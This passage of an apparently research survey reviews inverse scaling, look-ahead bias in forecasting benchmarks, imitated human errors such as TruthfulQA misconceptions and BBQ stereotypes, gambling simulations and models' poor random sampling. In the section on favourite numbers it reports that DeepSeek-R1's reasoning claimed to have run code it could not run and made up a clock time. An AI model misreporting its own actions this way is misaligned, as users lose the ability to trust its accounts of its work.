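The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before the events it will predict. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, selected by the date a crawler collected it. To keep later knowledge out of post-training, the researchers had a modern model write the practice questions and answers using only words from the source document and a short list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns.

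The researchers then had the models label about 61,000 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean test, the model for one year judged the next year's headlines, so it could not have seen the outcomes. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model judged the headlines from every year, the figure was 0.330, so about a seventh of its apparent predictive power disappeared in the clean test. In a separate regression, the difference between the two models' ratings helped predict returns, with a t-statistic of 10.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Newer training text might have improved the 2024 model in other ways, but Yan and colleagues think this unlikely because another family of date-limited models showed no steady improvement from year to year after 2014.

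These models are far smaller than current commercial ones. Those in the main results scored between 23% and 24% on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge, which is about the same as guessing. They show that look-ahead bias can be measured, but not how much of it a frontier model has. Measuring that the same way would require retraining a frontier model for every cutoff date.

Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, compared ordinary models with larger date-limited ones and claimed to find inverse scaling. The date-limited models belong to a commercial family called Pitinf and have a cutoff of January 2020. Each model managed a simulated portfolio of five large technology stocks, adjusting it monthly. One test covered April to September 2021, which falls within the ordinary models' training data, and the other covered July to December 2024. The table gives each portfolio's return minus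 the return from holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

| Model or strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small (under 10 billion) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium (under 100 billion) | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
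| Pitinf-Large (over 500 billion) | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

All three ordinary models did very well in 2021 and much worse in 2024, while the date-limited ones barely changed. This fits look-ahead bias. Benhenda also describes a "Scaling Paradox", in which larger ordinary models do worse on new data because their memories are stronger, while larger date-limited models do better. The first half of that claim doesn't match the results. The larger Llama model beat the smaller one in 2024 and lost less of its advantage. DeepSeek lost more of its advantage than either Llama model, but still beat the smaller one in 2024. DeepSeek also comes from another company, and Benhenda puts its cutoff in July 2024, the month the second test began.

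The Pitinf results fit the second half of the claim, but they are weak evidence. Each figure depends on six monthly decisions about five similar stocks, and the paper gives no margins of error. Random trading, which involves no memory, changed by more than ten points between the two periods, so the seven-point difference between the smallest and largest Pitinf models could easily be chance. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found a similar collapse in several published trading agents, with the best one's returns falling by half in newer data. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* cautions that such a fall isn't enough to show memorisation, because market conditions change too.

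### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Researchers can avoid retraining by testing a model only on events after its cutoff, but they need to know when that cutoff is. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) estimates models' cutoffs from how well they recall dated economic facts, so that researchers can compare these estimates with the dates the models and their developers state. There may also be too few later events for a reliable test. If a model scores 80% on thousands of old questions and 70% on 20 new ones, the difference could be due to memory or luck.

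Other leaks can remain if the outcome is known when someone writes the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that closes down. Few articles about its later results will exist, so a question-writer working from news reports is unlikely to ask about them. The existence of a question about a company therefore hints that the company survived. Search engines can also leak outcomes. One search limited to dates before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened that day.

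ForecastBench, a public test introduced by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), avoids these problems by asking only about events that have not yet happened. It regularly generates a new set of 1,000 questions. Some concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. The researchers compare the AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

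AI systems have improved quickly on this test. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from Cassi AI had overtaken them on those questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap that large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters, though the result is also compatible with a modest real difference.

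The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The institute acknowledges the weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July, estimated that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and that AI systems would match them in about six months.

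These results are evidence against the idea that forecasting in general gets worse as AI becomes more capable. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because Cassi's system searches for news, splits questions into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models, and the leaderboard doesn't separate the contribution of each part.

The market questions are also easier than they look, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price and each had a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test by luck, about 26 would seem to beat it.

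### Betting, trading and luck

Live trading and betting also rule out recall, but the results are very noisy. Suppose a model makes a series of bets that each win or lose one dollar. The table shows how many bets it takes for the expected profit to reach two standard errors, roughly the conventional threshold for ruling out chance.

| True win rate | Average profit per bet | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|
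| 60% | 20 cents | 96 |
| 55% | 10 cents | 396 |
| 52% | 4 cents | 2,496 |

Even with that many bets, bad luck would keep the model below the threshold about half the time. The model would need about twice as many bets to have an 80% chance of passing. Scoring stated probabilities instead doesn't remove the problem. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, always saying 0.6 has a better expected Brier score than always saying 0.5, but the expected advantage reaches two standard errors only after 384 flips.

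*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four frontier models on all 104 matches. The models differed little in accuracy, but their betting returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. If a model placed one equal bet per match at even odds, its return would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so by that rough measure none of the four returns is clearly different from zero. Longer odds or fewer bets would increase the error, and shorter odds would reduce it. All four models lost money on bets against the market.

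*KellyBench* (2026) had models develop their own betting strategies over a sports season. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several went bankrupt. The benchmark appears to use past matches, in which case any memory of the results should have helped. Its developers attribute the losses to poor adaptation to changing conditions and too little allowance for errors in the models' estimates. All five runs depend on the same season's results, so the average is less reliable than one from five independent runs.

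More capable models have not clearly done better at share trading. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that the top models on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, were not the best at live trading of US stocks and prediction-market contracts. This is weak evidence of inverse scaling, because users' votes don't measure trading skill and the better traders were not necessarily smaller models.

Live trading tests also tend to be short. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a trading contest that had run for two months, and criticises an earlier one that lasted 24 days. For a strategy with steady returns, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. To reach a t-statistic of 2 in two months, a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.9. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would consider good, would need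 four years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

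## Human errors about chance and evidence, learned from text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often misjudge odds, trust stereotypes and repeat popular myths. McKenzie and colleagues call copying such mistakes "unwanted imitation" and propose it as one of four causes of inverse scaling.

### The argument from imitation

The argument is that people's writing contains systematic errors, training rewards a model for predicting that writing, and larger models predict it better, so they should repeat the errors more often.

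Suppose that in the training text, a popular wrong answer follows a question 70% of the time and the right answer follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on this question. A model that matches the text has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99% would have a loss of 3.2, so training would push it towards the mistake. If testers always take the model's most likely answer, the result can change abruptly, because raising the wrong answer's probability from 45% to 55% turns a right answer into a wrong one.

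All three premises are broadly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because text also contains corrections. Suppose three quarters of the passages in the example come from casual web pages, where the answer is wrong 90% of the time, and the rest come from reference works, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The overall share of wrong answers is still 70%. A small model that can't distinguish the two kinds of source gives the wrong answer a probability of 70% everywhere. A larger model that can distinguish them gives it 90% on casual pages and 10% in reference works, which lowers the average loss to 0.33. The larger model is also more accurate than the small one whenever the prompt looks like a reference work.

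Post-training further complicates the argument because it rewards something other than predicting web text. It can weaken an error if the people who rate the model's answers know the facts, or strengthen it if they share the misconception. The argument is therefore strongest for base models given casually worded questions.

### Popular misconceptions

The best-known early evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given a model's training text. Its 817 questions were written to elicit such answers, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters answered "You smash a mirror." The 6.7-billion-parameter model answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the 175-billion-parameter model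 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo model, for example, was 17% less truthful than a much smaller one. The best of the models was the largest GPT-3, which answered 58% of questions truthfully when its prompt encouraged it to. A person with internet access scored 94%.

The scoring favours models that say little, because it counts "No comment" as truthful. The small model's reply about the mirror is true but uninformative. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt affected how truthful GPT-3 was but had little effect on that 21%. However, evasive answers can't explain the whole decline. In a multiple-choice version, where models can't avoid the question, the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion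 parameters was still 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions is another possible cause. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Selection like this can make a larger model appear worse than a smaller one when it isn't. If a small and a large model each got a random half of the drafts right, and the researchers kept only those the large model got wrong, the large model would score 0% and the small one about 50%.

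Two results suggest that the way the questions were selected doesn't fully explain why larger models were less truthful. Truthfulness also fell with size in model families that weren't used to choose the questions, although those models may share GPT-3's weaknesses. And when Lin and colleagues kept the sentence structure of the questions but removed the misconceptions, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the odd wording was not what made the larger models fail.

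Lin and colleagues list higher scores for later models, including WebGPT and InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, but these models still scored far below humans. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a high score from a current model may partly reflect memorised answers. TruthfulQA is best read as evidence about the base models of its time.

### An error in logic

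Modus Tollens is the only prize task in the unwanted imitation group. In one prompt, the premises are that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model has to judge whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does, but psychologists have long known that people make mistakes with this form of argument.

In most model series, accuracy fell from nearly 100% in the small models to nearly 0% in the large ones. It rose again in the two largest PaLM models, though the largest still did worse than the smallest. Both versions of GPT-4 were almost perfect.

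The fall looks dramatic partly because the right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". A small model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without reasoning, and a model with a slight bias towards "No" scores close to 0%. Adding invalid arguments would have shown whether models were reasoning or just favouring one word. For example, "If it rains, the match is off; it isn't raining; therefore the match is on" is invalid, because the match might be off for another reason.

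It is also unclear whether the larger models were copying people. The crowdworkers who checked the task agreed with the right answer 98.8% of the time, so people who are paid to answer carefully seldom get this version of the problem wrong. The models could have picked up the mistake from less careful writing. Or they may have rejected the conclusion because they had learned that many pets aren't dogs, and John could own a cat. That would also be a human-like error, since people tend to judge arguments by whether the conclusion is believable, but it differs from misapplying a rule of logic.

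### Stereotypes where the evidence is missing

Social bias is a clearer case of misjudging weak evidence. *BBQ* (2021) introduced a test with 58,492 questions about people from different social groups. Each question comes with an ambiguous context, which lacks the information needed to answer it, and a fuller one that supplies it. An invented example mentions a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old at a bus stop and asks which is forgetful. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains that one possible answer follows the stereotype, one goes against it, and the third is "Unknown". Only "Unknown" is right in the ambiguous context.

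Accuracy and bias measure different things. If a model answers "Unknown" 80% of the time, follows the stereotype 15% of the time and goes against it 5% of the time, its accuracy is 80% and its bias score is 0.10, which is 0.15 minus 0.05. A model that guesses at random has an accuracy of 33% and no bias. A model that always answers "Unknown" has perfect scores in ambiguous contexts but gets every question wrong when the context supplies the answer. A low bias score is therefore informative only alongside the results for contexts that supply the answer.

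Early results, including those from BIG-bench (a large collection of tests from many research groups), showed that larger models were more biased when the context was ambiguous. This fits the imitation argument, because a larger model has learned the stereotype better.

The pattern still appears in some base models. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) adapted the test to Spanish and Catalan and found that accuracy in ambiguous contexts fell as model size increased. The 1.7-billion-parameter base version of EuroLLM did best on the Spanish test, while the 9-billion-parameter base version was much less accurate and more biased. The smaller base model also beat the larger one in the FLOR and Salamandra families.

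Post-training can reverse the trend. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) tested models after 800 steps of RLHF and found that accuracy in ambiguous contexts rose with size. Accuracy was highest when the prompt told the model to avoid bias and to reason step by step. The Spanish and Catalan test used different models, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The 2023 result does show that larger models can learn to answer "Unknown" more reliably than smaller ones.

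Among recent assistants, a model's size predicts little about its social bias. *FAIRGAMER* (2025) measured this bias in models that play video-game characters. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the best average fairness score, 85.9%, ahead of models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest, 76.9%. The paper attributes the differences mainly to training data and post-training.

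Models of the same size can also differ in accuracy. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), an ordinary Qwen assistant with 7 billion parameters answered 92.9% of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for a Qwen model of the same size trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The gap was about one percentage point for a similar pair of Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

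### Common errors in judging chance

Psychologists have named many of the mistakes people make about chance. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result in a random process makes a different result more likely next. After five heads from a fair coin, another head is still as likely as a tail. Before the first flip, six heads in a row and five heads followed by a tail each had a probability of 1 in 64.

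Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose a group has 50 engineers and 950 lawyers, and a short description fits 80% of the engineers and 20% of the lawyers. That is 40 engineers and 190 lawyers, so someone who matches the description has a 17% chance of being an engineer. People who go by the description alone may put the chance at 80%.

In sample-size neglect, people forget that small samples vary more than large ones. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days in a hospital with 15 births a day, but on only about 7% of days in one with 45. Many people expect such days to be equally common in both hospitals.

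The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. If there is a 10% chance that Andrew is a scientist, and 90% of scientists are smart, the chance that he is a smart scientist is 9%. It can't exceed 10%, though "smart scientist" may sound more convincing than "scientist".

Probability matching is guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, someone who does this calls heads on 60% of flips and is right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always calling heads. Outcome bias, which Hindsight Neglect tests for, is judging a decision by how it turned out. An example is calling a bet on the same coin a mistake because it lost, even though its expected value was a gain of 2 dollars.

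### Are larger models more rational about chance?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta questions that psychologists designed for people. They chose an advanced large model, a smaller model of the same generation and an older model from each company. Ten of the questions concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and have right answers. The other six concern preferences, such as a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. Each model answered every question 100 times.

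The advanced large models did well on the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer most of the time on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. All four avoided the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy every time. Three of them answered the base-rate question correctly every time, while Claude 3 Opus never did. The questions don't cover probability matching or outcome bias.

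Preferences are harder to mark as right or wrong. In the first part of one question, the model receives 1,000 dollars and chooses between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the second part, it instead receives 2,000 dollars and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both times, the choice is between ending up with 1,500 dollars for certain and having an equal chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure thing when the options are described as gains and gamble when they are described as losses. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every response, while Llama 3 70B took the sure thing both times. The researchers count Llama's choices as rational, but not gambling both times, although that is equally consistent.

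The table shows the estimated difference in each kind of response, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between companies.

| Comparison | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model instead of smaller | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 |
| Newer model instead of older | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |

These results support the usual summary that larger models are more rational in their beliefs, but they give weaker support to its claim that larger models are more human-like in their preferences, because the 22-point rise in human-like answers is not statistically significant. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers to the preference questions, but some of the answers that replaced them were neither rational nor typical of people. With only six questions, one or two unusual ones can also change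 the result.

The comparison of model sizes is also uncertain, because several of the parameter counts are unofficial estimates. The researchers treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 without giving its parameter count, although GPT-4o scores slightly higher on MMLU. The two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, allow the clearest comparison because they have similar designs and training data. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

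Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power help larger models answer questions about beliefs correctly, while heavier use of RLHF teaches them human preferences, but they tested neither explanation. The results on beliefs still count against the simple imitation argument, under which larger models should commit the gambler's fallacy more often. The questions are famous textbook problems, and much of the writing about them explains the mistake, so learning to predict that text may well lead a model to the right answer. For the same reason, success on these questions is limited evidence that a model would avoid the same error in an unfamiliar setting.

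A forecasting task avoids this difficulty because no textbook contains the answer. The models were given a chart of 40 past values and had to forecast the next ones. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If that fraction is 0.2 and the last value was 30, the best forecast is 6. People tend to expect too much of the last value to carry over, and so treat noise as signal. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same mistake, especially when the true fraction was low. Their larger counterparts came close to the true fraction when forecasting one step ahead, which is the opposite of inverse scaling.

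The larger models' forecasts were less reliable five steps ahead. If the fraction is 0.6 and the last value was 30, the best forecast for five steps later is about 2, because 0.6⁵ is only 0.08. A forecaster who believes the fraction is 0.8 would say about 10. All three large models erred in this direction. They also overestimated the fraction one step ahead when the prompt described the type of process in more detail, though the extra detail had not affected people in the original experiment.

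Telling the twelve models to answer as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs. But on three of the questions about gambles, adding a summary of the mistakes people make and an instruction to avoid them lowered the share by 29 points compared with the simple instruction. Bini and colleagues suspect that the models had too much information to handle. Imitation could also explain the drop, because a detailed account of human errors might make the models more likely to produce them.

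### Slot machines

Gamblers often raise their bets after losing, hoping to win the money back. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested six models for this and similar habits. They use "addiction-like" only to describe betting patterns and do not claim that a model feels a craving.

Each model started with $100 and could play a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the bet with 30% probability, so a bet lost 10% of its value on average and the best decision was not to play. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a whole-dollar bet from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, with 32 different prompts.

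All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose how much to bet. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with chosen bets, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the highest rate. After a loss, the bet as a share of the remaining money rose by an average of 58% when the models chose the amount. With fixed bets it rose by 10%, because 10 dollars is a larger share of 90 than of 100.

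Raising bets after losses quickly leads to ruin. A player who starts with 100 dollars, bets 10 and doubles the bet after each loss has 30 dollars left after three losses. The player goes bankrupt by betting the 30 dollars and losing a fourth time, and the chance of losing the first four rounds is 24%. With fixed bets of 10 dollars, going bankrupt takes at least ten rounds, and the chance of losing all of the first ten is under 3%.

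Larger bets alone don't explain the difference. In a further test on three models, the fixed bet equalled the maximum the model could otherwise choose, but bankruptcy rates were still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the models chose their bets. Lee and colleagues then compared two kinds of choice, using Llama 3.1 8B and a maximum bet of 70 dollars. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its bet once and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round.

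Part of that gap arises because the model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed. In a similar comparison, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games and went bankrupt in 6 of those 56 (11%). When it could change its bet, it went bankrupt in 82% of all games.

The researchers conclude that imitation explains little of the difference between fixed and chosen bets. They showed some models an example game in which a player kept raising the bet, and this increased the bankruptcy rate in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply copying an example in the prompt, but it is little evidence about whether they were imitating their training text, because they could have learned from stories about gamblers long before they saw the example. Telling the models to maximise expected value did reduce the gap, so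 they could bet more cautiously than they did by default.

The experiment doesn't show inverse scaling either. It compares six models from different developers, and the one that went bankrupt most often is among the smallest.

### Biases from pretraining and from post-training

If errors come from imitating web text, they should arise in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that cognitive biases emerged in models trained to follow instructions. It did not determine where the biases came from, but suggested that questions and answers similar to those in the test might be common in the instruction data.

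Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion). They trained each model separately on its own data and on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to see how much the results varied by chance.

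They measured 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, they ask the model in one prompt what share of a budget to allocate. In the other, they first ask whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means bias in the usual human direction.

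Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that pretraining mattered more to the biases. On a measure of how cleanly the models form groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping them by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, so even the separation by pretraining was weak. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared sets of instruction data.

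The scores before and after instruction training complicate the conclusion. One of the biases is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 before its original instruction training and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. On invalid arguments, both models started near zero and ended with a strong bias. Itzhak and colleagues argue that pretraining had already created the biases in a hidden form, and that they became visible only after instruction training. A base model may also score near zero because it can't yet handle the question format, just as the smallest models answered at random in the prize tasks.

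OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and training text, so an effect of pretraining in this experiment could come from any of these. The researchers post-trained the models only on instruction examples, without RLHF, and to save computing power they adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The study also doesn't test whether mistakes in the training text produced the biases. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same text with and without the mistakes, which would also show directly whether larger models copy them more.

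## Random numbers, coin flips and dice

No single random number can be wrong, so researchers judge a model by the distribution of many outputs. Many developers release both a base model and its post-trained version, and comparing the two on these tests can help show whether human-like biases come from pretraining or post-training.

People are bad at producing random numbers. In 1976, the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. They pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies and found that 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7, compared with the 10% expected if every number were equally likely (Ansari, 2026, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*). Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, so they rule out 0 and 1 as endpoints, perhaps 5 as a midpoint, and the even numbers and multiples of 3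 as members of obvious groups, which leaves 7.

People who invent coin flips switch between heads and tails too often, a habit related to the gambler's fallacy. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that they switch about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. This makes long runs too rare. A run of five or more appears in 46% of 20-flip sequences from a fair coin, but in only 24% of those from someone who switches 60% of the time. Invented flips are also slightly predictable. A forecaster who always puts the chance of a switch at 60% would have an expected Brier score of 0.24 for such a person, while the best possible expected score for a fair coin is 0.25. Earlier research found that the best predictions of people's flips score just over 0.24.

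### From probabilities to a token

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software that runs the model converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum is over all tokens. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model is asked for a random number and only three tokens are possible.

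| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Near T = 0, the model always answers 7. At very high temperatures the three tokens become almost equally likely, but their ranking never changes.

Raising the temperature only weakly corrects a strong preference. If a model gives one of ten numbers a probability of 98% and divides the rest equally among the others, a temperature of 2 only lowers that number's probability to 70%. High temperatures also make nonsense more likely, because they raise the probability of every unlikely token, including those that aren't numbers.

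A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. To state the odds of rolling a four with a fair die, it must give a high probability to the words "one in six", but to simulate the roll, it must give each of six tokens a probability of one sixth. If 7 usually follows "pick a number from 1 to 10" in the training text, a model that predicts text well will answer 7 too often, even if it can explain clearly what a uniform distribution is.

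### One long list or a thousand separate requests

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. The simplest were a weighted coin, a uniform number between 0 and 1, and the bell curve. The hardest included distributions that occasionally produce extreme values. For each distribution, a model had to write 1,000 samples in a single answer, then give one sample in each of 1,000 separate requests. The model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its samples from the target at the 1% level, so a perfect generator would fail about one test in a hundred.

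When the models generated all their numbers in one long answer, the median model passed the test for one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed 40%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed one. A model writing a list can use its earlier numbers to correct an imbalance. In separate requests it has no access to its earlier answers, so the results depend entirely on its token probabilities for that prompt.

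A model can fail to imitate a weighted coin by always naming the likelier side, even though that predicts the coin well. In the weighted coin task, the models had to answer 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise. For a two-way choice, the paper's measure of distance is the gap between the model's share of ones and the share in a reference sample. A model that answered 1 every time would be about 0.30 away, and five of the 11 models had a distance of 0.32 in separate requests.

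Zhao and colleagues also report "inverse scaling", meaning that results got worse as the number of samples grew, not the size of the model. They tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, with between 50 and 2,000 samples. In a single answer, the distance from the target rose steadily once the list passed 1,000 numbers.

When each flip is a separate request, a larger sample mainly makes an existing bias easier to detect. Suppose a model outputs heads 75% of the time when the target is 70%. The gap is about one standard error after 100 flips and nearly five after 2,000, though the model hasn't changed. The researchers report that the distance from the target also drifted upwards, which their analysis doesn't predict, since every request has the same prompt and no memory of the others.

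The failures also appear in practical tasks. When six models were told to write multiple-choice questions and place the correct answer at random, GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5%. A student who always chose C would pass many such tests without reading the questions. When the models were told to describe people wearing coats, with seven colours equally likely, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

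*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on a larger set of 448 problems, which include everyday situations such as the number of faulty parts found in an inspection. Each model answered every problem 100 times, and failed a problem only if its answers differed from the target distribution by an amount that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. Even with this lenient threshold, the best of 20 models, Nemotron 3 Super, solved only 32.6% of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave plausible individual answers, and the fault appeared only when many of them were combined. It solved 97.8% of the problems when judged on two answers to each, and 4.7% when judged on 100.

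### Favourite numbers

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. He used seven languages and six temperatures and repeated each combination 100 times, for 75,600 requests in total. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, the models strongly favoured 7, which GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose about 80% of the time. The language of the prompt made some difference, with DeepSeek-R1 favouring 5 in Chinese and Llama 3.1 favouring 8 in Chinese and Russian.

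He concludes that the largest models were no more random than the smaller ones. This is weak evidence about size, because the developers of the two supposedly large models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, don't publish their parameter counts. His index of randomness also divides by the square root of the temperature, so the same set of answers scores about 4.5 times higher at a temperature of 0.1 than at 2.

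DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning includes several sensible methods. In more than 60% of cases it proposed using Python's random-number function, and in many it claimed to have run the code, though it had no way to run any. One answer used the seconds from a current time of 3:14:23, which must have been made up because the model had no clock. The reasoning sometimes lasted several minutes, but the model's choices were still about as limited as those of the other models.

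Newer models are also biased towards particular answers, which differ from model to model. An open dataset of one-word answers from July 2026 covers 165 models. Qwen3 Max Thinking picked 42 in all 30 requests for a number from 1 to 100 and always answered heads when asked to flip a coin, according to *Qwen3 Max Thinking Behavioral Fingerprint*. *GPT-5.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* shows that GPT-5.1 picked 57 most often, in 10 of 30 answers, and answered heads 67% of the time. These biases are distinctive enough to help expose a company that sells access to one model under another's name. A check based on 40 combinations of question and language wrongly rejected genuine models 7.3% of the time and wrongly accepted impostors at the same rate.

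Many models favour some of the same answers. In an informal die-roll test that Mihalik describes in *Picking a Random Number*, every model answered 4 most often, and each company had at least one model that always did. Models also converge on words. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time.

### Coin flips

Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models to flip either one fair coin or 20. When asked for a single flip at a temperature of 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 always answered heads, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 did so between 81% and 90% of the time. People also favour heads, starting about 80% of their invented sequences with it, but most of the models had a stronger bias.

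The models' sequences alternated too much as well. A fair coin switches an average of 3.5 times in eight flips, and most of the models switched about five times even at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often alternated perfectly. Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin would do about 6% of the time.

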